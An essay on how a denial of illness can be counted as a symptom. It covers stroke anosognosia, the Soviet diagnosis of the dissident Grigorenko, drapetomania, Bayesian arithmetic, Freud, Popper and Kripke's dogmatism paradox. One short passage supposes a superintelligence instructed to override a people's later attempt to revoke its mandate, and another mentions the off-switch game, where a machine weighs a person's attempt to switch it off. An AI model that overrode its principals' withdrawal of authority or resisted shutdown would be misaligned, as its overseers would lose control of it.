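# Lack of Insight and the Diagnosis of Dissent as Illness

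## Diagnoses that count their own rejection as a symptom

For some neurological and psychiatric conditions, doctors count a patient's rejection of the diagnosis as a symptom, although a healthy person might reject it too. They have good grounds for this with some brain-damaged people, who cannot tell that half of their body is paralyzed. Psychiatrists reason in much the same way about many people with schizophrenia or mania, but that reasoning is more disputed. Governments have also used it against dissidents. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents as mentally ill, and they could treat a dissident's insistence that he was sane as further evidence of illness.

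*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes a man of 63 who had bled into the right side of his brain. Five weeks later he had no movement left in his left arm or leg. He complained of nothing, and he could not understand why nobody would help him get up and walk. When the doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out the right one. When the doctor asked whether he could move the left, he took hold of it with the right and gave it a hard shake. (Cold water in the ear can lift this kind of unawareness for a while, and it did so for him.)

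Pyotr Grigorenko was a Soviet major general who headed the cybernetics department at the Frunze Academy, a military college in Moscow, before he became an open critic of the government. The authorities arrested him in Tashkent in May 1969. That August, four psychiatrists there examined him for about three hours and judged him of sound mind. The investigators then sent him to the Serbsky Institute of Forensic Psychiatry in Moscow, where a second commission questioned him for twenty minutes. The *Forensic Psychiatric Report on Petr Grigorenko* (1969) records the second commission's finding that he was mentally ill and needed treatment in a psychiatric hospital.

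Grigorenko wrote down what the Moscow commission asked him and smuggled the manuscript out of prison. The underground Moscow journal *Chronicle of Current Events* printed a condensed version, *Grigorenko's prison diary, February 1970* (1970). In this account, the chairman kept pointing out that Grigorenko had no doubt his actions were normal, although he had conceded after an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital that similar actions were mistaken. Grigorenko answered that he had made political mistakes in 1963 and 1964 but had not needed psychiatry to correct them. He said that if only a person who submits to every arbitrary act of officials counts as normal, then he was abnormal. The wording comes from Grigorenko and from editors who sympathised with him, so it is not a neutral transcript.

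A doctor could write "does not know he is ill" in both men's files. In the stroke patient's case this refers to an arm that anyone at the bedside can lift and watch drop, while in Grigorenko's it refers to political conduct that he thought normal and the commission did not. *The fate of Pyotr Grigorenko, June 1970* (1970), in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reports that two men in plain clothes visited him in the hospital that month and suggested that he renounce his beliefs. A psychiatrist may also hope that a deluded patient will give up a belief, but these visitors would not give their names, and after Grigorenko refused to talk to them he had to take his exercise with a group of aggressive inmates.

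### Insight and anosognosia

Psychiatrists say that such patients lack *insight*, which means recognising that they are ill, that particular experiences are symptoms, and that they need treatment. A woman who has been hearing her neighbours plot against her shows awareness of illness if she says she has been unwell, relabels a symptom if she says the voices came from her own mind, and accepts treatment if she agrees that she needs help with them. A patient can have one part of insight without the others. She might accept that the voices were a symptom but still refuse the tablets because they make her sleep fourteen hours a day.

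That last possibility is one reason the concept has critics. In *Insight into "Insight"*, Awais Aftab sets out several of their objections before defending a narrower version of the concept. The journalist Rob Wipond points to surveys in which the most common reasons patients give for refusing psychiatric drugs are that the drugs help too little and the side effects are too severe. Rachel Aviv, a writer on psychiatry, makes the more basic charge that insight measures how far a patient agrees with the doctor. If she is right, a doctor who records "poor insight" is recording the patient's disagreement as a clinical finding.

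Aftab, a psychiatrist, accepts that doctors misuse the term in this way. He would define insight as awareness that something anomalous has happened to one's mind, that it has affected one's life, and that one's experience has become disconnected from the reality other people share. This definition doesn't refer to diagnostic labels or theories of cause, so a patient who says "spiritual crisis" need not have less insight than one who says "chemical imbalance". He also denies that the dispute is usually between one doctor and one patient. At a hearing on forced medication that he attended, the judge asked the patient about his involvement with the CIA, and the man's answer made it clear to everyone in the room that he was deluded. This is a good reply to Aviv for cases as obvious as that one, but it depends on a judge, relatives and friends who are free to side with the patient. Grigorenko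 faced the Moscow commission without a relative or friend, and by his account the authorities had denied him any contact with his family.

Neurologists use a narrower term, *anosognosia*, which means that brain damage or disease has left someone unaware of their own disability or illness. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined it from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge" in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (1914). Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, and Babinski described two women who had it on the left. One stayed silent and motionless when he asked her to move her left arm, "just as if the request concerned someone else" (translated by Azouvi and Peskine in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*). The other said, "It is not as if I am paralyzed" (quoted by Langer and Bogousslavsky in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere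 Syndromes*, 2025).

Babinski worded his claim carefully, telling the Neurological Society of Paris that his patients were unaware or *seemed* unaware of their paralysis. Later writers disagree about how much further he went. Viader, in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, finds that he asked whether the unawareness was real or feigned and never firmly chose, while Langer and Bogousslavsky write that he concluded it was not feigned. A third possibility is that some patients partly know they are paralysed but cannot bear to know it. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that several of Babinski's patients had for years dreaded the disability they now ignored. However, the unawareness can be selective, which counts against a general refusal of bad news. One of the early patients complained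 about an old phlebitis, an inflammation of a vein, but did not mention her paralysis.

Some psychiatrists now also use the word "anosognosia" for people with psychosis (hallucinations or delusions). *Is anosognosia a delusion, a negative symptom, or a cognitive deficit?* (2022), an article in *Current Psychiatry*, does so without reservation and cites abnormalities in the frontal and parietal lobes and the insula of people with schizophrenia. This use is disputed. A neurologist can point to the limp arm and the damaged brain, but a psychiatrist diagnosing schizophrenia relies mostly on what the patient says and does, including the patient's denial of being ill.

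### Self-sealing diagnosis

A diagnosis is *self-sealing* when someone applies it so that both accepting it and rejecting it count in its favour, or so that no possible response counts against it. The Moscow commission's questions to Grigorenko come close to this. The doctors credited psychiatry with making him normal during the years he kept quiet after his first confinement. When he resumed his criticism and called it normal, they saw a return to his old ways. He said he had kept quiet because he was working as a loader and was exhausted. Nothing in his account suggests that the commission checked whether this was true.

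He had met something similar in 1964, when a Serbsky doctor asked him what he could have lacked, on an academy salary of 800 roubles a month, that turned him against the state. He decided that she considered any man who gave up money for a cause insane, and told her only that she would not understand and that he "couldn't breathe". He recalled that she wrote this down with evident pleasure, as the remark of a lunatic.

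Complaints about confinement can also be counted as symptoms. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (1984) records Charles Fairbanks, an American State Department official, reading to Congress from the diagnosis of another dissident, Vladimir Borisov: "he takes the hospital for a concentration camp and the doctors for sadists". Fairbanks was a Cold War witness quoting selectively, and a psychotic patient might well say this without it being true. But a sane man in a brutal hospital would say it too, and under this diagnosis he could not report the brutality without seeming to show a symptom.

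Doctors count a stroke patient's denial that his left arm is paralysed as a symptom, but he can still prove them wrong by raising it. Whether a diagnosis can be corrected depends on how people use it, so a label such as schizophrenia can be open to correction in one clinic but not in another.

### Ill, unaware, and open to being overruled

The statement "He does not know he is ill" makes two claims, that the person is ill and that he does not know it. Listeners often add a third, that others may therefore overrule him. The *Current Psychiatry* article covers all three in a few lines, saying that patients with acute psychosis deny that anything is wrong and refuse care, and that doctors often have to hospitalise them against their will to give them drugs they do not believe they need. Each claim may be true of a given patient, but each needs its own evidence.

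It is sometimes easy to establish that a patient is ill. Aftab has treated deluded patients who denied having severe diabetes or HIV infection when objective tests showed that they had it. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) explain in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* that a routine neurological examination demonstrates the weakness in paralysis, and that the examiner asks the patient about it separately, before and after the demonstration. If the Tashkent psychiatrists were right that Grigorenko was not ill, he could not have been unaware of an illness, whatever he said about it.

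It is harder to establish whether the patient really does not know. Azouvi and Peskine describe people who deny any weakness yet never try to leave their chair, as though part of them knew about it. Others admit they are paralysed and then try to walk or knit. People who are not psychotic may deny an illness because they fear the consequences of the label, in which case they know they are ill and deny it as a tactic.

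A patient's unawareness also doesn't settle what anyone may do about it. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that the families of Babinski's patients considered the ignorance a mercy and insisted that the doctors leave it undisturbed. In ordinary medicine, the test for overruling a patient is *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to oneself, reason about it and express a choice. Lack of insight can damage those abilities, but it is a different finding. David and Ariyo (2021), who defend the concept in *Insight is a useful construct in clinical assessments if used wisely*, stress that the capacity standards in most legislation do not include an assessment of insight. They also acknowledge reports of clinicians using "lack of insight" in place of the fuller evaluation. A clinician who does this treats the patient's disagreement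 as sufficient evidence for all three claims.

### Chaadayev and drapetomania

Russian authorities treated dissent as illness even before the Soviet Union existed. In 1836 the philosopher Pyotr Chaadayev published an article on the backwardness of Russian society, which angered Tsar Nicholas I. The authorities declared him insane and kept him under house arrest for a year, as Tobin (2013) recounts in *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems*. They treated the article itself as sufficient evidence of illness, so the diagnosis did not depend on Chaadayev denying that he was ill. Soviet psychiatrists later had a more elaborate set of diagnoses, including sluggish schizophrenia, whose symptoms were mild enough to fit many people.

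In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright coined the name *drapetomania*, from the Greek for a runaway, for a supposed disease that made slaves flee their owners. Tobin mentions it along with a companion diagnosis for slaves who refused to work and destroyed property. The defining sign of drapetomania was escape, with no separate symptom such as a limp arm or a hallucination. The only reason to call escape a symptom was the assumption that a healthy slave would stay. Under that assumption, a slave who said he ran away because he wanted to be free would have been describing his illness.

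### A mandate that expects its own withdrawal

The same pattern could arise outside a hospital. Suppose that a people decides to be governed by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human being at nearly every intellectual task. The *mandate* is the grant of authority under which it governs, including any instruction about later attempts to withdraw that authority. A *revocation* is such an attempt, made by the people who granted the mandate. They might worry that they will later panic in a crisis, fall for a demagogue, or tire of rules they were right to adopt. So they tell the superintelligence to expect attempts at revocation and to treat them as temptation, much as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his orders once he could hear the Sirens. An *anticipated temptation* is a future change of mind that the people predicted and asked the superintelligence to override. Years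 later they say that they have thought again and want their authority back. They may have lapsed as they feared, or they may have learned something they did not know when they granted the mandate, and in both cases they will insist that their judgement is sound.

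## When a denial is evidence of illness

A denial is evidence of illness only if ill people deny being ill more often than well people do. Suppose doctors tell a group of people that they all have a certain mental illness, when only some of them do. Most people with this illness cannot tell that they are ill, so 97% of them deny it. Of the well people, 99% deny it, because they don't have it. These figures are invented, but the pattern would probably be similar for any serious psychiatric diagnosis, since few well people would accept one.

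| | Deny being ill | Accept being ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 291 | 9 | 300 |
| Well | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Total | 984 | 16 | 1,000 |

Before anyone answers, the chance that a given person is ill is 30%. Among the 984 who deny being ill, 291 are ill (29.6%). Among the 16 who accept it, 9 are ill (about 56%). A denial therefore gives the doctors only very slightly less reason to think the person is ill.

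Bayes' rule gives the same results without a table. Under the rule, the updated odds of a hypothesis are the starting odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio* of an observation, which is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds of illness here start at 3 to 7. For a denial, the ratio is 0.97 divided by 0.99, or about 0.98, so the odds barely change. For an acceptance, it is 0.03 divided by 0.01, or 3, so the odds become 9 to 7.

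The doctors put the chance of illness at 29.6% in 98.4% of cases and at about 56% in the other 1.6%. The weighted average must be exactly 30%, because the ill people who deny and the ill people who accept together make up all the ill people. If one answer raises the chance of illness, the other must lower it. Counting silence or evasion as replies doesn't change this, since the average then includes them too. A self-sealing diagnosis, which treats every reply as evidence of illness, breaks this rule. If a doctor knows that she will be surer of the illness whatever the patient replies, she ought to be that sure already, and then there is no point in asking him.

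Even if every ill person denied being ill, a denial would raise the chance of illness only from 30% to 30.2%, because the 693 well people would still be denying it too. The share of well people who deny being ill matters far more. Suppose that accepting the diagnosis is the way to get released, and that half of the well people therefore accept it while the ill go on denying it as before. Then 291 of the 641 people who deny it are ill, or 45%, so denial is real evidence of illness. The Serbsky doctor who, by Grigorenko's account, asked him about his salary in 1964 may have reasoned along these lines. That reasoning depends on how sane people behave under pressure, which she could not learn from him alone. The same pressure also makes acceptance useless as evidence of illness, since 350 of the 359 people who now accept the diagnosis are well.

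What a patient says while denying that he is ill can tell a doctor more than the denial itself. If he says that the CIA has switched his medical records, that may be a delusion, whether or not he agrees that he is ill. Vehemence is much weaker evidence, because a sane man whom doctors have locked up also has good reason to be vehement.

### Once the illness is established

Doctors can learn much more from a denial if they already know the patient is ill. For this they need an *independent marker*, a sign of the illness that they can establish without relying on whether the patient accepts the diagnosis, such as a stroke patient's limp arm. They can then exclude the 700 well people from the comparison. Suppose 290 of the 300 ill people are unaware of their illness and deny it. The other ten know they are ill. Nine of them say so, and one denies it because he is afraid of losing his job.

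An unaware patient is now ten times as likely to deny the illness as an aware one. If the doctors had put the chance that a particular patient was unaware at 50%, his denial would raise it to 91%.

If someone is ill, their denial can show that they are unaware of it, because patients who know they are ill rarely deny it. But a denial hardly ever shows that someone is ill, since well people nearly always deny being ill.

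### Freud's answer to his critics

Psychoanalysts faced this objection decades before the Soviet cases. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, held that people keep painful memories and wishes out of awareness by *repression*, and that patients resist an analyst who tries to bring them back. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) recalls a well-known scientist's complaint that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose". The scientist objected that analysts take a patient's agreement with an interpretation to show that it is right, and dismiss disagreement as resistance, which they take to show the same thing.

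Freud's reply concerns the *construction*, a piece of forgotten early life that the analyst puts together and tells to the patient. The analyst might tell a man that as a small boy he thought he owned his mother, until a new baby came and she left him for a while. Freud concedes that a "No" from the patient does not usually make the analyst give up a construction, but he says that analysts don't trust a "Yes" either. The patient may agree to keep the analyst away from something worse, so a "Yes" has no value unless the patient then produces new memories that complete the story. A "No" may occasionally be legitimate dissent, but it is far more often resistance, and something other than the construction may have caused that resistance. Freud concludes that the patient's denial "is no evidence of the correctness of a construction".

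That agrees with the arithmetic, and a doctor who followed it could not use a denial to establish an illness. But Freud does not fully follow it himself, because a few lines later he writes that the only safe way to read a "No" is as a sign that the construction is incomplete. On that reading, a doctor cannot tell a patient who rejects a construction because it is false from one who rejects it because it leaves something out.

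Freud had gone further in other writings. *Constructions en analyse (2011)*, a commentary in French and German, quotes his earlier remark, in the case of a young woman he called Dora, that an unconscious "No" does not exist at all. In a 1923 footnote he added that a patient who exclaims "I didn't think that" is in effect saying yes, it was unconscious. And in his essay on negation, a patient says of a figure in a dream, "It's not my mother". e-flux's *Not Mother* retells this example, in which Freud takes it as settled that the figure is the patient's mother. Freud's inference has some basis. If nobody had suggested the mother, it is informative that the patient thought of her, though "perhaps it's my mother" would have been just as informative. But a patient who knew what analysts tend to ask about might also have been anticipating the question.

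In the 1937 paper Freud relies instead on indirect confirmations, which he calls entirely trustworthy. One is the remark "I've never thought of that", which he translates as "Yes, you're right this time". Another is an association that resembles the construction. His example of this comes from outside analysis. A colleague brought in his young wife because she refused to sleep with him, and Freud warned her that her refusal might damage her husband's health or break up the marriage. The husband interrupted, "The Englishman you diagnosed as suffering from a cerebral tumour has died too." Freud took the "too" to mean that he was right again. But the husband had brought his wife there to hear such a warning. His slip may show that he believed Freud, but it isn't evidence about his wife or his health.

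The reply "I've never thought of that" is similarly weak evidence that a construction is true. It would be good evidence if patients said it often after true constructions and seldom after false ones. Freud gives no figures for either, and it is a natural thing to say about an event that never happened.

Freud does name a result that counts against a construction. If it is wrong, he says, the patient is unaffected and answers neither "Yes" nor "No". If nothing further develops, the analyst should conclude that he has made a mistake and in due course admit it. Freud adds that certain patients, such as those with a strong sense of guilt, get visibly worse after a construction that is right or nearly right, and show no change after one that is wrong. These predictions could fail, but they have no time limit, since Freud allows that a reaction may only be postponed. He compares the analyst to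 a servant in a farce who answers every question with "All will become clear in the course of future developments." An analyst who means this seriously must at some point be willing to say that enough has happened to judge the construction.

### Popper and Grünbaum

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought the problem was the theory itself. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for whom "whatever happened always confirmed" the theory. They said unbelievers refused to see the truth, either because it was against their class interest or because of repressions that were "crying aloud for treatment". Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* quotes his 1974 statement that Freud's theory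 "simply does not have potential falsifiers".

He did not think more clinical experience would help. In a passage that *Developments in the Logic and the Sociology of Science* reproduces, he argued that doctors interpret what they see in the light of their theories, so it will tend to look like support. To get real support, they have to decide beforehand what would refute the theory, and then try to refute it.

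The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum agreed that the evidence for psychoanalysis was poor but thought Popper was wrong about why, because Freud's claims could be tested. In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (2010), a summary of his book, Grünbaum argues that what patients say in analysis may be an artifact of what the analyst expects. An analyst who believes in a construction may lead the patient to produce memories that fit it, without either of them noticing. The patient would then produce those memories whether the construction was true or false, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

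One of Freud's examples shows how easily this could happen. A patient kept dreaming of the name "Jauner". Freud suggested that he meant "Gauner", a swindler, and the patient objected that this was too far-fetched, but said "jewagt" where he should have said "gewagt". Freud was delighted, because the patient had made the very swap of "g" and "j" that he was denying. He had also heard Freud propose that swap a moment earlier, which might be enough to cause the slip. Freud thought that critics enormously exaggerated the danger of suggestion, and stated that he had never abused it in his own practice. That is an assurance from the person whose influence is in question. (He also drew on evidence from outside the consulting room, such as direct observation of children, where this particular worry is smaller.)

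Freud's rule about untouched patients suggests that Grünbaum has the stronger argument, at least about the 1937 paper. An analyst who follows the rule will drop some constructions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing could count against them. But he may still keep many false ones, because his patients have learned what he hopes to hear. Grünbaum was also more cautious about labels. He told the interview site Simply Charly that he had refrained from calling Freud's work "pseudo-science", partly because philosophers had largely failed to find a test that distinguishes science from other kinds of belief.

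A psychiatrist would meet Popper's criticism by writing down, before the interview, what would persuade her that the patient was well. To meet Grünbaum's, someone who didn't know her conclusion would also have to question the patient.

### Theories that account for their critics

Popper later said that people can "immunize" any theory against criticism, and he credited the word to the German philosopher Hans Albert. In lecture slides, Ondráček (2021) quotes Popper as adding that some immunizations must be ruled out, since otherwise every theory becomes unfalsifiable.

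Philosophers now distinguish two ways of protecting a belief. An *immunising strategy* is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the theory when it is in trouble. For example, an analyst whose patient has not responded to a construction for a year might say that the response is merely delayed. An *epistemic defence mechanism* is part of the theory from the start. Repression is an example, because anyone who accepts Freud's account of it already expects objections and has a name for them. Defenders who add excuses one at a time may notice how many they have made. With a built-in defence, they get no such warning, because each objection seems to confirm the theory. This may be why such beliefs last longer than their critics expect.

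Most psychiatric diagnoses do not include denial of illness in their definition. A doctor can diagnose schizophrenia from hallucinations and delusions without considering whether the patient agrees. If she adds that people with schizophrenia usually deny being ill, that may be true and useful, but she can then give the same answer to any patient who disputes the diagnosis, whether or not the patient is ill.

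### The dogmatism paradox

A psychiatrist need not count a denial in favour of a diagnosis in order to make the diagnosis impossible to correct. She can simply ignore everything against it. In 1972 the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a lecture in Cambridge with an argument that seems to permit this. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the numbered steps from the version he published in 2011. The argument applies to anything that anyone knows, and for a diagnosis it would run as follows:

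1. The psychiatrist knows that the patient is ill.
2. If the patient is ill, then any evidence that he is well is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She can work this out for herself, so she knows that any evidence that he is well is misleading.
4. She wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one, and she knows that this is what will happen if she lets such evidence change her mind.
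5. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence change her mind.

Each step looks reasonable, and the conclusion is a recipe for never correcting a mistake.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the best-known reply, which is that new evidence can change what a person knows. A psychiatrist who knows today that her patient is ill may also know that any evidence of his sanity would mislead her. But tomorrow she may get so much of that evidence that she no longer knows he is ill, and so no longer knows that the evidence is misleading.

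Roy Sorensen developed this point with an example about a parked car, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Paradoxes* and in Sharon and Spectre's *Dogmatism Repuzzled*. A driver remembers leaving his car in the car park. He can infer that if his reliable friend Doug reports it missing, Doug's report is misleading. Doug then tells him that he saw a car just like it being towed away. The driver should now give up the conditional he inferred, not use it to dismiss Doug's report. Sorensen calls such a conditional *junk knowledge* because the driver knows it only as long as he has no occasion to use it. The Moscow psychiatrists were in a similar position, since their colleagues in Tashkent had already found Grigorenko sane. A Moscow psychiatrist already convinced that Grigorenko was ill could have inferred that any finding of sanity must be wrong, but that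 inference was not a good reason to dismiss the actual finding once he had it.

Kripke was not satisfied with Harman's reply, because a quick-thinking dogmatist can resolve in advance to avoid the evidence, and if she never meets it, nothing disturbs what she knows. Sharon and Spectre press a related point, using a case from the philosopher John Hawthorne. A football fan reads in *The Times* that Manchester United won. He trusts the report, and it is true. He infers that if *The Guardian* has printed a different result, *The Guardian* is wrong. It has printed a different result, but he doesn't see it, so he never has a reason to abandon the inference. Most people are reluctant to say that he knew *The Guardian* would be wrong if it disagreed. Sharon and Spectre complain that on Harman's view "knowledge isn't vulnerable until it is". They think the puzzle seriously challenges the principle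 that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know.

A hospital psychiatrist who never talks to the patient's wife or employer will never hear what they would have said in his favour. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* distinguishes someone who has resolved to ignore contrary evidence from someone who just never happens to be influenced by it, and treats only the first as possibly irrational. That may be the right way to assign blame, but the distinction makes no difference to the patient.

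Harman's reply also does not cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge by itself. Suppose a psychiatrist is 90% sure that a man is ill. Ten people who know him each describe an ordinary, sensible interaction with him, and each account is 80% as likely if he is ill as if he is well. If she dismisses each account because it is too weak to change her mind, she is still 90% sure after the tenth. If she counts them all, and they are independent, she should be about 49% sure.

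Some philosophers still think a little dogmatism is justified. The 2016 paper argues that it can be all right to ignore evidence against something one really knows, if the aim is only to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. It compares this to a gravely ill woman who has a cup of medicine that would cure her. In one sense she should drink it, even if she has no idea what it is. In the same sense, someone who knows a truth should hold on to it. But a psychiatrist who is wrong about her patient can feel just as certain as one who is right. The argument starts from the premise that the patient is ill, so it can't help anyone trying to find out whether he is.

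A more practical defence draws on the work of the physicist Robert Millikan. He measured the charge of the electron using tiny charged drops, and left out many whose values lay far from the rest. In 1978 the historian of physics Gerald Holton went through Millikan's notebooks and was shocked at how much had gone unreported. The philosopher Rachel Fraser sees a vicious circle in this, since Millikan used the result to choose the data and the data to support the result. A defender would answer that when most of the evidence is strong and fits together, it can expose a few stray readings as errors. But Millikan gave the stray drops no weight, while a psychiatrist who treats a denial as a symptom counts it as further evidence for her diagnosis.

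Checking a patient's denial usually takes little effort. As *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that gathering more evidence before a decision maximises the decision's expected value when doing so takes almost no effort. Asking Grigorenko's workmates a few questions would have tested his claim that exhaustion, not psychiatry, had kept him quiet.

### Theories that predict their own denial

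The best defence of self-sealing reasoning is that a theory can be true and correctly predict that people will deny it. The traveller Gontran de Poncins begins a chapter about Father Henry, an Arctic missionary, by warning his readers, "You are going to doubt my word," and adding, "Yet what I say is true". He then tells them that a man can live without complaint in an ice-house built for seals, at fifty-five degrees below zero. Their doubt should not count against him, since he predicted it and anyone would expect it. But a traveller who had made up Father Henry could have written the same warning, so their doubt is not evidence that the story is true.

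A psychiatrist can say something similar about a patient who denies being ill, and she will be right that his denial does not refute her. In the invented example, it lowers the chance that he is ill only from 30% to 29.6%. The problem comes if she claims the denial as support for her diagnosis. Her hypothesis may be that the patient is ill *and does not know it*, and a denial does support that combined hypothesis. Of the 1,000 people in the example, 290 (29.0%) are ill and unaware, and they make up 29.5% of the 984 who deny being ill. Their share rises because the denial rules out the 16 people who accepted the diagnosis, nine of them ill and seven well, and none of the 290 was among them. Someone who looks only at the combined hypothesis will see its probability rise with every denial and may not notice that the chance of illness has fallen slightly.

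There is also a logical reason why a patient with a delusion can't accept the diagnosis while he has it. Sorensen calls a statement a *blindspot* for someone if it could be true but that person cannot rationally believe it. "The neighbours are not plotting against me, but I believe they are" is a blindspot for the man who says it, though his doctor can believe the same thing about him. The evidence that convinces her he is making this mistake can at best make him drop the belief, and then he is no longer making it. This counts in the psychiatrist's favour, but it is just as true of a sane person with a sound belief. Grigorenko could not have believed that his criticism of the government was correct while agreeing that it was a delusion.

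Advance warning sometimes justifies discounting what someone says. If an auditor has learned that a company intends to show him a biased selection of its accounts, he can rightly give that selection little weight, because he has evidence about how the company chose it, and someone else could check that evidence. He couldn't justify this just by reasoning that the company is guilty and that whatever it shows him must therefore be misleading. AI researchers model a similar choice as the off-switch game, in which a machine decides how much weight to give a person who tries to switch it off. To discount that person's judgment, the machine would need some evidence that he is mistaken, beyond the fact that he wants to switch it off.

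When a diagnosis predicts that a patient will deny being ill, the denial can support the diagnosis if well people would not respond in the same way. Nearly all well people would deny being paralysed, but hardly any would hold out the right hand when a doctor asked for the left, or shake a limp left arm hard to prove that it could move.

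## Measuring unawareness of illness in stroke and psychosis

Neurologists can test a stroke patient's arm without relying on his opinion of it. This lets them study denial of paralysis in experiments, some as simple as handing the patient a pair of gloves. Psychiatrists who study psychosis mostly have to rely on interviews and questionnaires, and many of their questions measure whether the patient agrees with his doctors.

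### Testing the arm and the denial separately

Babinski asked his two patients to move the left arm and noted what they did and said. Researchers now give the weakness and the denial separate scores. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, measured strength on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 5 (normal). For denial they used a four-point scale that the neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published in 1986:

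- 0: the patient mentions the paralysis when someone asks in general terms what is wrong.
- 1: He mentions it only when someone asks about the strength of his limbs.
- 2: He admits it only after the examiner has demonstrated it.
- 3: He never admits it.

In a later version of the interview, a patient who denies any weakness must try to touch the examiner's hand with his left hand and then say whether he managed it. In another questionnaire, the examiner tells the patient, "The doctors tell me that there is some paralysis in your arm", and asks if he agrees. This question asks about agreement with doctors, but that is not a problem here because the strength test has already shown whether the doctors are right.

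The scores can still mislead. As Beccherle and colleagues point out, a patient who knows he is paralysed may not mention it because he is in pain from something else. A patient who sits through the same interview several times may learn the expected answers. Estimates of how many patients are unaware after right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54.1%, depending on the method. Pacella and colleagues cite rates that fall from 32% immediately after the stroke to 18% within the first week and 5% at six months.

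Interviews also work badly for people with damage to the left hemisphere, who have often lost some of their language. Researchers devised a test for them that uses drawings of everyday tasks. Patients mark how well they could do each task, and the examiner compares their answers with those of a caregiver. A few drawings show tasks that nobody could do, to catch patients who are answering at random. On this test, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of unawareness. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) notes that some unaware patients claim to have just clapped their hands.

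A patient might deny his paralysis while knowing about it. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran tested this in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995) by offering patients a choice between a two-handed task and a one-handed one. They chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials, without getting frustrated or learning from repeated failures. He concluded that they had no hidden knowledge of the paralysis. That may be true of his patients, but others avoid two-handed tasks while insisting that nothing is wrong.

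Beccherle and colleagues describe another experiment, which does not rely on the patient's opinion. The researchers told patients who were unaware of their paralysis to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed hand at the same time. The paralysed hand drew nothing, but the healthy hand's lines bent into ovals because the patients' brains were still planning the circles. This would be hard to fake, and a patient who was merely refusing to admit his paralysis would have no reason to try.

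### Restoring awareness

Ramachandran also stimulated the balance organs of one patient, BM, by running cold water into her left ear. She then said she had been paralysed continuously for several days. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes a 76-year-old woman, apparently the same patient, who sat in a wheelchair after a stroke and insisted that her left side was not paralysed. Her answers to other questions were perfectly coherent. The water restored her awareness of her body, but only temporarily.

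BM's arm was the same before and after the water, so only her awareness of it had changed. She could also report on the days when she had been denying the paralysis, which suggests that her brain had stored the information without her having access to it. Cold water in the ear is a shock, and might just have made her more alert or more willing to please, but a later case makes that less likely. The patient in *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* had damage to the left hemisphere, could not move the right side of the body, and had trouble with language and skilled movements. After the cold water, the unawareness improved dramatically, as did the patient's *neglect*, a failure to attend to one side of space or of the body. The other problems did not change. If the water had only raised alertness, one would expect at least some improvement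 in language.

*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found only nine treatment studies since 2006, each with one to eight patients. Some of the more lasting results came from video. One patient recovered awareness immediately and permanently when she watched a recording of her own examination. Another improved dramatically with video but then relapsed. Gainotti adds that the change distressed this patient so much that he later tried to avoid the treatment, which fits the idea that some patients deny a paralysis because they can't bear it. In an experiment with eight patients, criticism such as "This is wrong" improved awareness, while praise made no difference.

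These samples are tiny, and nobody knows how many similar patients watched a video and still denied that they were ill. But when the video worked, the patient changed her mind by looking at evidence her doctors could also see, without having to take their word for it.

### Gloves, cutlery and shirts

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, studied what unaware patients learn from failing at something. They recruited 26 people from seven stroke wards in London, all with right-hemisphere damage and a paralysed left side. Eleven were unaware of the paralysis and fifteen were aware. Average left-arm strength was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.09 out of 5 in the unaware group and 0.08 in the aware group.

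The examiner put an object on the table, such as a pair of gloves, a knife and fork, or a shirt, 30 centimetres to the left or right of the patient's midline. The patient rated from 0 to 10 how well he could use it with both hands. He then tried for up to a minute, rated how well he had done, and rated again how well he could do it, with 0 being the correct answer each time.

Before trying, the unaware patients rated themselves much higher than the aware ones did. After trying, most admitted that they had failed. Their next predictions stayed close to that admission if the object had been on the right, but rose again if it had been on the left. A patient could admit that he had just failed to put on the gloves and then immediately say that he would be able to put them on.

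Kirsch and colleagues explain this with a simple rule for updating beliefs:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (observed result − old estimate)

Here *w* is the weight the patient gives to what he has just seen. Suppose he first rates himself at 8 and then rates his attempt at 0. If *w* is 1, his new estimate is 0. If *w* is a quarter, it is 6, and he has learned very little. The researchers tried estimating *w* from the patient's stated confidence and from tests of his neglect. For objects on the left, the version based on neglect came closer to what patients said. This suggests that patients noticed the failure but gave it too little weight when it happened on the side they tended to ignore.

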